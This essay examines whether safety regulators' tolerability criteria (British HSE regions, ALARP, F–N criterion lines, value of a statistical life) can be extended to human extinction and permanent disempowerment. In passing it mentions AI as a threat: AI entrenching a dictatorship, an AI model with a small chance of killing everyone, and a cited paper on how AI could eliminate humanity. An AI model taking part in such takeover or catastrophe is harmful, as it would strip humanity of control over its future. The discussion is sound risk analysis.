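# Tolerability criteria for human extinction and permanent disempowerment

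## Tolerability criteria and existential catastrophe: the basic terms

A tolerability criterion is a rule for how much risk of a given harm people may accept, and on what conditions. Safety regulators use such criteria to judge whether a chemical works may keep operating beside a housing estate, or whether a nuclear power station is safe enough to run. Numerical criteria measure harm in deaths. It is a separate question whether any such criterion can cover human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future that might kill few people. Discussing that question requires terms from industrial safety, economics and philosophy.

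### The three regions of the British scheme

Great Britain's scheme is a good starting point because the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has explained its reasoning publicly. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), also by HSE, extended the framework beyond the nuclear industry. HSE still relies on the framework. In June 2025 it was reviewing the related guidelines for its inspectors, but said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

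In this scheme, "tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable". People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is. To tolerate a risk is to live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further where possible.

HSE sorts risks into three regions, which it calls unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. An activity in the unacceptable region must stop whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. An activity in the tolerable region may continue if the operator assesses the risk on the best available evidence, keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and reviews it periodically. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are about as small as those people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually require further action to reduce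 them.

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people plainly is not. No formula covers the cases between. For high risks, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) takes as its starting point that costs may reach ten times the benefits.

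The boundaries between the regions are yearly probabilities of death for one person. For a member of the public, HSE sets the upper limit of the tolerable region at 1 in 10,000 and the lower limit at 1 in a million. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 and the lower limit is the same. HSE based these figures largely on the risks people already accepted. A risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. HSE reasoned that the public's limit should be at least ten times stricter, which happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home. For new nuclear power stations, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000. It calls all of these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate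 in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the workers' limit of 1 in 1,000.

### Three ways of counting deaths

Individual risk is the probability, usually per year, that a hazard kills a particular person. The boundaries just given are limits on individual risk. Regulators normally apply them to a hypothetical person with high exposure, such as someone who lives on the site boundary of a nuclear plant. The limits are based on equity, the principle that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so they do not depend on how many other people share the exposure.

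Societal risk is the risk that one event kills many people. Analysts draw it as an F–N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. A criterion line on the same graph marks the level above which a hazard counts as intolerable. HSE fixes one point on this line: an accident at a single major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. That figure came from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major accident hazards, extended the point to a line by assuming a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. Frequency multiplied by deaths therefore stays at 0.01 along the line, and the limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 per year. The same guidance preferred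 to measure societal risk by expected deaths, meaning the probability of an event multiplied by the number it would kill. HSE warns that its 50-death criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. HSE calls it the value of preventing a fatality and in 2001 set it at about £1 million. If a measure cuts the yearly risk of each of 100,000 people by 1 in 100,000, it prevents one death a year on average. If each person would pay £10 a year for that cut, preventing the death is worth £1 million. This figure values small reductions in risk, not the life of an identifiable person. HSE uses it to compare the costs and benefits of safety measures, mostly in the tolerable region, but also considers other factors. One reason is that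 comparing costs and benefits alone sets no upper limit on risk, whereas in HSE's view society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood".

Calculations in money use four more terms. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits and harms get less weight than present ones. In 2001 HSE used 6%, but it also raised the value of safety benefits by 4% a year to allow for growing incomes. At 6% alone, a benefit of £1 a century from now counts for about 0.3 pence today; with the 4% increase, it counts for about 15 pence. HSE added that these conventions may need to be re-examined when costs and benefits lie far in the future. The risk aversion coefficient, which economists write as gamma or theta, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In the usual models, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an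 extra pound if the coefficient is 1, and quarters it if the coefficient is 2. Break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which taking a gamble and refusing it are equally good under a given model. Quasi-option value is the value of delaying an irreversible choice to make it with better information.

### What the methods take for granted

Individual limits, criterion lines and VSL share some assumptions that are so ordinary in industrial safety that they rarely need stating.

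Tolerability criteria generally treat deaths as the harm. HSE has proposed numerical criteria only for narrow categories of risk, chiefly the risk of individual deaths and of multiple-fatality accidents. Regulators know that this omits other harms. ONR lists evacuation, contaminated land and food bans among the societal concerns that a nuclear accident would raise, yet the target it uses to measure those concerns applies to accidents that could cause 100 or more deaths. HSE noted in 2001 that there was no agreed weight for the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations.

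Another assumption is that a functioning society will survive the event, learn from it and compensate its victims. After several fatal accidents with tower cranes, HSE investigated, tested the mechanical failures and worked with the industry on a revised British Standard. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, which injured over 40 people and cost an estimated £1 billion, was followed by an inquiry and then by new principles for how company boards should handle process safety. British nuclear law provides for liability and compensation after an accident.

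The methods also depend on harmful events recurring often enough for someone to check the figures. Falls from scaffolding do so every year. This is less true of major nuclear accidents, where ONR acknowledges limited historical experience and greater uncertainty. Engineers therefore break an accident that may never have happened before into a chain of smaller failures, each with a known rate in other plants, and combine the rates. HSE used this method to estimate that the chance of a large radioactive release from a modern station was significantly below 1 in 100,000 per year.

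Extinction would leave no survivors and could not recur, whereas a permanent loss of control might cause few deaths but leave billions of people with no power to correct anything that goes wrong.

### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition is adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2013 called a risk existential if it threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy that life's chances of developing well (reported in ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). "Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term for the risk of serious damage on a world scale. One proposed threshold is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, which humanity could survive.

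Existential catastrophe is harder to define precisely than it looks. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, begins with the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species. But extinction is certain eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. And if humans evolved into another species, or were succeeded by beings with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, that need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view. The revised definition is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This still excludes cases that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most people in misery, or a change of climate that permanently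 reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

Greaves therefore uses extinction as a yardstick and counts any event that is nearly as bad, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. This assumes that premature extinction is enormously bad, which some people deny. The assumption follows naturally if the goodness of the world is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. It is less clear on "person-affecting" views of population ethics, or on views that give strong priority to reducing suffering. Some also hold that humans harm other animals so much that an early end would be a net gain. Greaves makes the assumption for simplicity and leaves open what yardstick those who reject it should use.

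The yardstick can measure how things actually turn out or what one should expect when the event happens. If the definition looks to actual outcomes, nobody living just after a dictatorship's takeover can be sure that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might yet fall. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2015 a definition by loss of expected value, which avoids this, and Greaves refines it. Let V₀ be the expected value of the future on present evidence, V_C its expected value supposing that event C happens, and V_X its expected value supposing that humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

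V₀ − V_C > α(V₀ − V_X),

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. If V₀ is 100 and V_X is 0, an event that lowers the expected value to 40 qualifies at 50% and fails at 90%.

"Supposing that C happens" raises a difficulty, which Greaves illustrates with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else still has hope. If people later discover the truth, their expectations collapse, and a definition based on updating on new evidence would class the discovery as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers to count only what an event causes, which places the catastrophe at the takeover. She suggests that a definition based on the loss of humanity's "potential", properly understood, is equivalent. The case is awkward for a regulator on any definition, because the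 worst may already have happened without any deaths to reveal it.

Three outcomes matter most for tolerability criteria. Extinction is the premature end of humanity. Unrecoverable collapse leaves people alive but never able to rebuild an advanced civilisation. Permanent disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not many people die. Greaves's test is based on the value of the future, so such a loss meets it only if the future that follows is drastically worse.

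### Stating the size of a risk

A probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret unless it is stated per year, per event or over a set period. Annual risk is the probability of catastrophe in a given year, provided it has not happened before. Risk per event is the probability that a single act, such as one run of an experiment, causes the catastrophe. If that risk is 1 in a million per run, a hundred runs a year give an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000. Cumulative risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in a stated period. If the annual risk p stays constant for T years, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − p)^T, so 1 in 10,000 per year comes to just under 1 in 100 over a century.

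A risk estimate is someone's best judgement of a probability, while a risk bound is a figure that, according to some argument, the true risk does not exceed. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an example of each. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued in 2019 from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the annual probability of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. This is a bound, so the true figure could be far lower, although Seth Baum has objected that the survival record does not reflect how natural threats might interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pathogens is an estimate, and it covers the coming century. Spread evenly over a hundred years, it is about 1 in 2,950 per year, roughly 300 times the natural bound. If both figures are right, the true factor is at least that large, because the natural risk may be below its bound.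 Dividing the two published figures without converting them to the same period would give a factor of 29,000.

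## Converting an extinction probability into individual risk and expected deaths

Suppose a hazard has probability p of causing human extinction in a given year, and that extinction would kill everyone within that year. Two short calculations convert p into individual risk and expected deaths, the quantities that safety regulators use.

If the probability of extinction is p, everyone's individual risk is also p, because everyone dies from this hazard if extinction happens and survives it otherwise. There is therefore no need to look for the most exposed person.

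The expected number of deaths is the sum of everyone's individual risks. If 8 billion people each have a probability p of dying, the sum is 8 billion times p. This is the same whether people would die separately or all at once, because expected values add even when the outcomes are correlated.

| Annual extinction probability (also each person's yearly risk) | Expected deaths per year | HSE's region for a member of the public |
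|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | Upper limit of tolerable |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | Tolerable |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | Upper limit of broadly acceptable |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | Broadly acceptable |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | Broadly acceptable |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | Broadly acceptable |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | Broadly acceptable |
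| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | Broadly acceptable |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | Broadly acceptable |

If the probability of extinction is 1 in a million per year, each person's risk meets HSE's limit for the broadly acceptable region, yet expected deaths are 8,000 a year. Expected deaths fall below one a year only if the annual probability is less than 1 in 8 billion.

The two measures diverge because individual limits ignore the number of people exposed, which for most hazards is small. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) gives an example from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it was below 1 in a million per year for the people most at risk, typically a few to a few hundred people. If five people face an annual risk of 1 in a million, one death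 is expected every 200,000 years. If everyone on Earth faces the same risk, expected deaths are 1.6 billion times higher.

### Dying together

Some hazards, such as electrocution, strike people independently. If such a hazard gave each of 8 billion people a 1 in a million chance of death every year, its individual risk and expected deaths would be the same as those of a 1 in a million annual chance of extinction. The independent hazard would kill about 8,000 people a year, nearly always between 7,700 and 8,300, and the survivors could investigate the deaths and improve the wiring. The extinction hazard has a 1 in a million chance of killing everybody in a given year and otherwise kills nobody. The standard deviation of yearly deaths is about 90 for the independent hazard and about 8 million for the extinction hazard.

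Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) define this difference precisely in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. They call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it has the same average but a wider spread. They prove that, for any given set of individual risks, the most catastrophic distribution is the one in which deaths coincide as far as possible. If everyone's risk is equal, this means that either everyone dies or no one does, so by this definition no hazard with the same individual risks can be more catastrophic than extinction.

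When expected deaths are equal, a wider spread of possible death tolls can be better or worse. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, compare two cases of air travel. The US President and Vice President fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. If each flight crashes with probability p, flying together carries a probability p of losing both leaders. Flying separately cuts this to p² but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least one. Expected deaths are 2p either way. In the other case, from 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of them defective. He thought they should fly together, because then hardly any outcome would leave some of them bereaved. Extinction would also leave nobody bereaved, but it would leave nobody to carry on, which is what separating the President and Vice President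 is meant to prevent.

Expected deaths do not reflect any of these considerations. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared a 1 in a million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and the certainty of 200 deaths, all of which have 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would deal with the threat to 200 million first. He thinks that losing about two-thirds of the US population, even with a third surviving, would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people.

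### From a small risk to certain deaths

Kent uses expected deaths to judge whether a risk of catastrophe is acceptable, arguing that a probability p of killing N people is at least as bad as the certain death of p × N people. M denotes this expected number of deaths, and C(n) denotes the harm to society from n deaths.

1. Society is risk averse, or at best neutral, so it regards a gamble as at least as bad as the average of its outcomes. The cost of running the risk is therefore at least p × C(N).
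2. Costs rise at least in proportion to deaths, so the cost per death is no lower in a larger disaster. C(N) is therefore at least N/M times C(M).
3. Since M = pN, N/M equals 1/p. It follows that p × C(N) is at least C(M), the cost of M certain deaths.

Kent states the second premise only as a comparison between N deaths and one. The conclusion requires comparing N deaths with M, but this comparison follows from the concave utility function Kent also assumes. If both premises hold, a 1 in a million chance of extinction is at least as bad as the certain death of 8,000 people.

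The conversion is useful because people have firmer views about deaths that are certain to happen than about tiny probabilities. Kent applied it to a particle collider for which one safety study had given a risk bound equivalent to at most 120 expected deaths. Kent thought the experiment would never have been politically authorised if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that most people would have set the limit at around ten deaths or fewer. Critics had objected that such arguments ignore the benefits of taking a risk. Kent replied that people who would refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for the experiment have already taken its benefits into account. The reply works for that experiment but does not give a general limit, since a project with much larger benefits might justify a higher one.

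Surveys suggest that many people do not share the premises. Rheinberger and Treich tabulated 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people accepted catastrophe, meaning they preferred the option whose possible death tolls were more spread out or gave priority to preventing small accidents. Three showed aversion to catastrophe and three were mixed. In one study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. The single accident was judged worse by 20% of them, and the separate accidents by 67%.

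Rheinberger's study of road deaths shows how much the second premise matters. Participants' choices implied that the harm of an accident is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, so each additional death counts for slightly less. If that rule held up to 8 billion deaths, a 1 in a million chance of extinction would be as bad as about 580 certain deaths. With a power of 1.2, it would be as bad as 80,000 certain deaths.

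The figure of 580 is not a credible estimate, because the road study dealt with one to six deaths a year and most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk. Rheinberger and Treich also discuss "psychophysical numbing", people's inability to respond emotionally to large numbers of deaths, which may explain the answers but does not justify them. For a 1 in a million risk, Kent's conclusion requires only that the death of everyone be at least as bad per person as the death of 8,000 people. It does not depend on how people compare railway accidents. Someone who would prefer one large train crash to thirty small ones can consistently accept Kent's premise, because society survives the large crash.

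### Whether the multiplication is absurd

According to Kent, Álvaro de Rújula, who led a panel on collider safety at the European physics laboratory CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound on the risk by the world's population. His view is appealing, partly because the most likely result of such an experiment is no deaths. Kent also acknowledges that most people calmly accept a 1 in 50 million chance of death, which is comparable to a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack.

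But both observations apply equally to ordinary safety regulation. Each neighbour of a chemical works may reasonably ignore a 1 in 100,000 risk, and in most years nobody dies, yet HSE multiplies the risk by the number of neighbours to decide what a safety measure is worth. For ordinary hazards, actual deaths across many sites and years eventually come close to the expected number. This never happens with extinction, so the figure cannot be checked against experience, but that does not refute either of Kent's premises.

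A more serious worry concerns very small probabilities. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers a 1 in a million chance that a new AI model kills everyone and calculates the same 8,000 expected deaths. He gives the figure "very serious weight" but will not call the risk morally prohibited on that basis alone, because the calculation reminds him of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies any finite sacrifice. Such reasoning could let far-fetched possibilities decide everything. Häggström points out that crossing a street probably has more than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and nobody should stay at home for that reason.

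Pascal's problem arises when the stakes can grow as fast as the probabilities shrink, as they may if the calculation includes future generations. The problem has less force when the calculation counts only people now alive. At most 8 billion people can then die, so a sufficiently small probability always yields a negligible result. At 1 in 10³⁰, for example, expected deaths are 8 × 10⁻²¹. British regulators also routinely use a probability of 1 in a million, so it is not an unusual figure. Anyone who accepts it for nuclear waste but refuses to multiply it by the world's population needs a reason why deaths should count for less when everyone dies.

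### Fairness against catastrophe aversion

Individual limits are meant to spread risk fairly. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that this aim conflicts with aversion to catastrophe.

Distributing risk more fairly can make it more likely that everyone dies, even if expected deaths stay the same. In an example based on figures from Bernard and colleagues, one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and another has a 1 in 4 chance, and the two risks are independent. Expected deaths are 0.75, and the chance that both die is 1 in 8, or 12.5%. If the risk is shared equally, so that each person has a 3 in 8 chance of dying, expected deaths are still 0.75, but the chance that both die rises to 9 in 64, or about 14%.

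People disagree about which aim should prevail. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked whether it was better for a group to lose one unidentified member for certain or for every member to face an independent risk, with the same expected number of deaths. In a group of 100, the independent risks leave a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 people asked approved of the certain loss, which is what someone averse to catastrophe would choose. When other researchers repeated the study, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

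Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent both before and after the change. Bernard and colleagues drop this assumption and find that the conflict is no longer inevitable. In the example, once each person has a 3 in 8 chance of dying, the chance that both die can be anything from zero to 3 in 8, depending on how their risks are correlated. A fairer distribution always makes the situation more catastrophic if this correlation stays the same or rises, but less catastrophic if it falls far enough. Bernard and colleagues imagine a car navigation system that makes the risk fairer by narrowing the gap between good and bad drivers, but contains a software fault that could disable every car on the same day.

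Extinction is the extreme case, with perfectly equal risks and perfectly correlated deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes fairness in the risks people run from fairness in who dies, and extinction satisfies both because it spares nobody at others' expense. A planner who cared only about equal outcomes would therefore prefer a 1 in a million chance of extinction to 8,000 scattered deaths a year, which is a good reason not to rely on equality alone. If an extinction risk meets an individual limit, nobody bears more than the permitted share of risk, but whether humanity should run the risk at all remains an open question.

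The gap also matters for practical choices. Suppose a refuge could protect 10,000 people, who could then rebuild, from a hazard with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone else. The refuge would prevent the hazard from causing human extinction, but it would reduce expected deaths only from 8,000 to 7,999.99 a year. Nearly everyone's individual risk would stay the same, and fairness would count against the refuge because it favours a few people.

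### The evolutionary case for fearing shared risk

Biology provides another reason to treat shared risk as worse than independent risk. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) restates an earlier argument of Robson's. In the example, each organism leaves either one or four offspring, with equal probability, and then dies. If the numbers are independent, a large population multiplies by the average, 2.5, in every generation. If all organisms in a generation leave the same randomly drawn number, the population multiplies by one in about half of the generations and by four in the others, which over the long run is equivalent to doubling every generation.

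When individuals face independent risks, a population's long-run growth rate is the logarithm of the average number of offspring. When they share the risk, it is the average of the logarithms, which is lower. Organisms that avoid shared risks therefore leave more descendants, so natural selection favours aversion to those risks. A population dies out if a shared risk leaves all its members without offspring, however fast it grew before, but only grows more slowly if a few members independently have none.

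This result depends on how one describes the risk. Robson and Samuelson discuss work by the economists Robatto and Szentes, who model growth as a continuous rate and find that shared risk does not affect long-run growth. The two results are compatible because they compare the risky population with different riskless ones. In the example, a population that always grew at the average of the two continuous rates would double each generation, as the risky one does in the long run. The risky population falls behind only a population that always multiplies by 2.5.

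Robson and Samuelson then let fertility and death rates vary with age, and the difference returns, though not always in the expected direction. Rare shared shocks to fertility at older ages reduce long-run growth, but rare shared shocks to death rates at any age increase it. This makes it harder to derive a general fear of disasters from evolution, although the model covers changes in death rates that part of the population survives. Their later paper, *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds* (2022), finds that evolution can favour arbitrarily strong aversion to shared risk if people need a minimum level of consumption to have children.

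Even if it were well established that people evolved an aversion to shared losses, that would explain the preference without showing that policy should follow it, and people do not reliably show the preference. Rheinberger and Treich report an experiment in which people would pay more to insure against independent losses than against shared ones. Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, cite studies in which people were less willing to buy earthquake insurance when the description of the risk stressed the whole community rather than themselves. For floods, they suggest that people expect help from the government or their neighbours, but nobody could provide that help after an extinction.

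## Extending F–N limits to the whole human population

Regulators use a criterion line on an F–N graph to limit the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. The frequency limit is lower for larger accidents, and the line's slope determines how much lower. Regulators drew these lines for hazards such as chemical works and pipelines, but anyone can extend them mathematically to 8 billion deaths.

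### Building a criterion line

A straight criterion line needs an anchor point and a slope. The anchor is a judgement about one size of accident, such as 50 deaths, and the slope extends that judgement to other sizes. The formula is

F(N) = k / N^a,

where F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people, a is the slope and k is the limit at one death. (Engineers often write the slope as −a, because the line falls.) F–N graphs have logarithmic axes, so the formula plots as a straight line that drops by a factor of 10^a for every tenfold rise in deaths. If the anchor allows a frequency F₀ at N₀ deaths, then k is F₀ × N₀^a.

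TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook chapter, calls a slope of 1 risk neutral and a slope of 2 risk averse. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer with a slope of 1 and a hundred times rarer with a slope of 2. The usual reason for the steeper slope is that the public may mind 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths on the roads.

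A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a national limit on the yearly deaths from an activity, which also leads to a slope of 2. The expected number of deaths plus three standard deviations must not exceed 100 times a policy factor, which is smaller for risks that people do not choose or benefit from. If a rare accident kills N people with probability p, the standard deviation is about N√p, far more than the expected number, pN. Limiting the standard deviation therefore amounts to limiting N²p, which gives the slope of 2. If the policy factor is 0.03 and 1,000 independent sites share the national limit, k is 0.001, the value in the line that Dutch authorities use.

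### From 50 deaths to 8 billion

The British calculation starts from HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. With a slope of 1, k is 50/5,000, or 0.01. At 8 billion deaths, the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 800 billion, per year. HSE's withdrawn guidance placed the boundary of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times lower, which would be 1 in 80 trillion per year for the same number of deaths.

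Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid ter verduidelijking en als handvat bij artikel 7.18* (2024), a guide for planning officials, gives three points on the Dutch line for fixed installations: 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. All three fit the formula 0.001/N², where N is the number of deaths. For 8 billion deaths, the formula gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year.

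The table also includes a hypothetical line that combines the British anchor with the Dutch slope.

| Deaths (N or more) | British line (0.01/N) | British anchor, slope 2 (0.5/N²) | Dutch line (0.001/N²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
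| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 6.4 × 10²² |

At 8 billion deaths, the British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of 80 billion. Most of this difference comes from the slope. Changing the slope from 1 to 2 while keeping the British anchor lowers the limit by a factor of 160 million (8 billion divided by 50). The remaining factor of 500 comes from the anchors, since the Dutch line is already 500 times stricter at 50 deaths.

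The anchors are also hard to transfer. The Dutch k is based on an assumed 1,000 sites. If a single hazard were allotted the whole national allowance, k would be 1 and the limit for extinction would be 1,000 times higher. It is unclear how many activities should share an allowance for human extinction, or which country's allowance should apply.

The extended British line is the looser of the two, but it is still far stricter than the limits on individual risk. HSE's upper limit for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 per year, is 80 million times higher. A hazard that threatened everyone could therefore be tolerable under HSE's individual limit and still far exceed the extended one.

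HSE values F–N curves partly because they can be used to compare industrial accidents with the natural disasters that society has to live with. For extinction, the nearest equivalent is the upper bound on natural risk of 1 in 870,000 per year, which is about 900,000 times the extended British limit of 1 in 800 billion. The history of the genus *Homo* is much too short to show that natural risk is that low.

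### A flat curve under a falling line

The F–N curve of a chemical plant normally slopes downwards, because small accidents are more frequent than large ones. An analyst can compare the curve with the criterion line at many points and check the left-hand part against past accidents.

A hazard that can only cause extinction has a flat F–N curve. Because F covers events that kill N *or more* people, an event that kills 8 billion counts at every value of N. If its annual probability is p, the curve stays at height p from one death to 8 billion, then drops to zero. The criterion line falls across this whole range, so the limit is lowest at 8 billion deaths, and that limit determines whether the hazard meets the criterion.

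Suppose the annual probability of extinction, p, is 1 in 10 million, which means 800 expected deaths a year. The flat curve crosses the British line at 100,000 deaths and is above it for larger numbers. If the graph stopped at 10,000 deaths, the hazard would appear to pass, at a tenth of the limit. The curve crosses the Dutch line at 100 deaths. If that line stopped at 1,000 deaths, the last point in the provincial guide, the effective limit on extinction would be 1 in a billion per year instead of 1 in 6.4 × 10²².

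The decisive point, at 8 billion deaths, is therefore outside the range regulators meant these lines to cover. HSE doubted whether its anchor point was valid even for a dam failure. No accident record could show what risk of 8 billion deaths people tolerate.

TU Delft's general form of the criterion also allows cut-offs, which could replace the far end of the line. A cut-off on deaths would make any accident above a certain size intolerable, however improbable. Applied to extinction, it would forbid any action with a non-zero chance of causing it, which on Häggström's reasoning includes crossing a street. A cut-off on frequency would exempt every event rarer than a chosen figure, whatever its consequences. Either cut-off would set a limit for extinction, but it would need a justification that the rest of the line doesn't provide.

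Some hazards that could cause extinction could also cause smaller disasters. An engineered pandemic, for example, might kill a million people or a billion, so its F–N curve would also have steps at those death tolls. The smaller disasters alone might then make it fail the criterion, whatever anyone thought about the extinction end of the curve.

### The end of the axis

The N axis counts deaths, so it cannot extend beyond the number of people alive. Near that maximum, it hardly distinguishes between outcomes that differ enormously. If 99% of humanity died, N would be 7.92 billion; if everyone died, it would be 8 billion. On a logarithmic graph one metre wide, the two points would be less than half a millimetre apart. The British limit is 1% lower for extinction than for the death of 99% of humanity, and the Dutch limit is 2% lower. Yet 80 million survivors might rebuild, and the axis leaves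 out people not yet born, including the survivors' descendants.

A steeper slope cannot fix this. To make the limit for extinction ten times stricter than the limit for killing 99% of people, the slope would have to be about 229. On such a line, an accident that killed 100 people would have to be 2²²⁹ times rarer than one that killed 50.

Because the axis counts deaths, the limit for extinction also depends on population size. In about 1800 the world had roughly 1 billion people, so extinction would have meant 1 billion deaths. The British line would have allowed a probability eight times as high as it does now, and the Dutch line 64 times as high, even though extinction would have ended the same species.

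*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more broadly against a single scale of damage. It describes existential catastrophe by three separate features: biological survival, the capacity of civilisation and meaningful human agency. These need not share a scale. Even all three together are not enough to tell whether a loss is permanent, because similar losses may be reversible in one setting and not in another. A death toll measures only part of biological survival. A permanent loss of human control with few deaths would appear at the far left of an F–N graph, among the minor accidents, or not at all.

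### Inconsistent verdicts

Criterion lines have faults even within their usual range. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) objects that they are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the argument.

To apply a criterion line, an analyst divides the hazard's frequency by the limit at each value of N. The hazard is intolerable if the largest ratio is above 1, regardless of the rest of the curve. A plant whose curve lies exactly on the British line up to 1,000 deaths and then stops would therefore pass, with about 0.075 expected deaths a year. A plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years on average would fail, although its expected deaths are about a sixth as high.

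The charge of inconsistency arises when a regulator judges two hazards together. Evans and Høj use the limit line 1/N and two imaginary systems, one with an accident that kills 10 people every ten years on average and the other with an accident that kills 100 people once a century on average. Each system is exactly at its limit, so consistency requires the pair to be exactly at the combined limit, 2/N. But in the combined system, accidents that kill 10 or more people happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2, and those that kill 100 or more happen 0.01 times a year, against a limit of 0.02. The largest ratio of frequency to limit is 0.55, so the pair appears to be below its limit, though neither system has changed.

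Judging the two systems together can even reverse the verdict. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would fail alone with a ratio of 1.5, but the pair would pass with a ratio of about 0.83. This is because the first system's limit includes an allowance for accidents that kill 100 people, which it cannot cause, and the second system can use that allowance when the two are combined. In the same way, a laboratory whose extinction risk was 1.5 times the extended British limit would pass if a regulator judged it together with a tolerable chemical works that could never kill more than 50 people.

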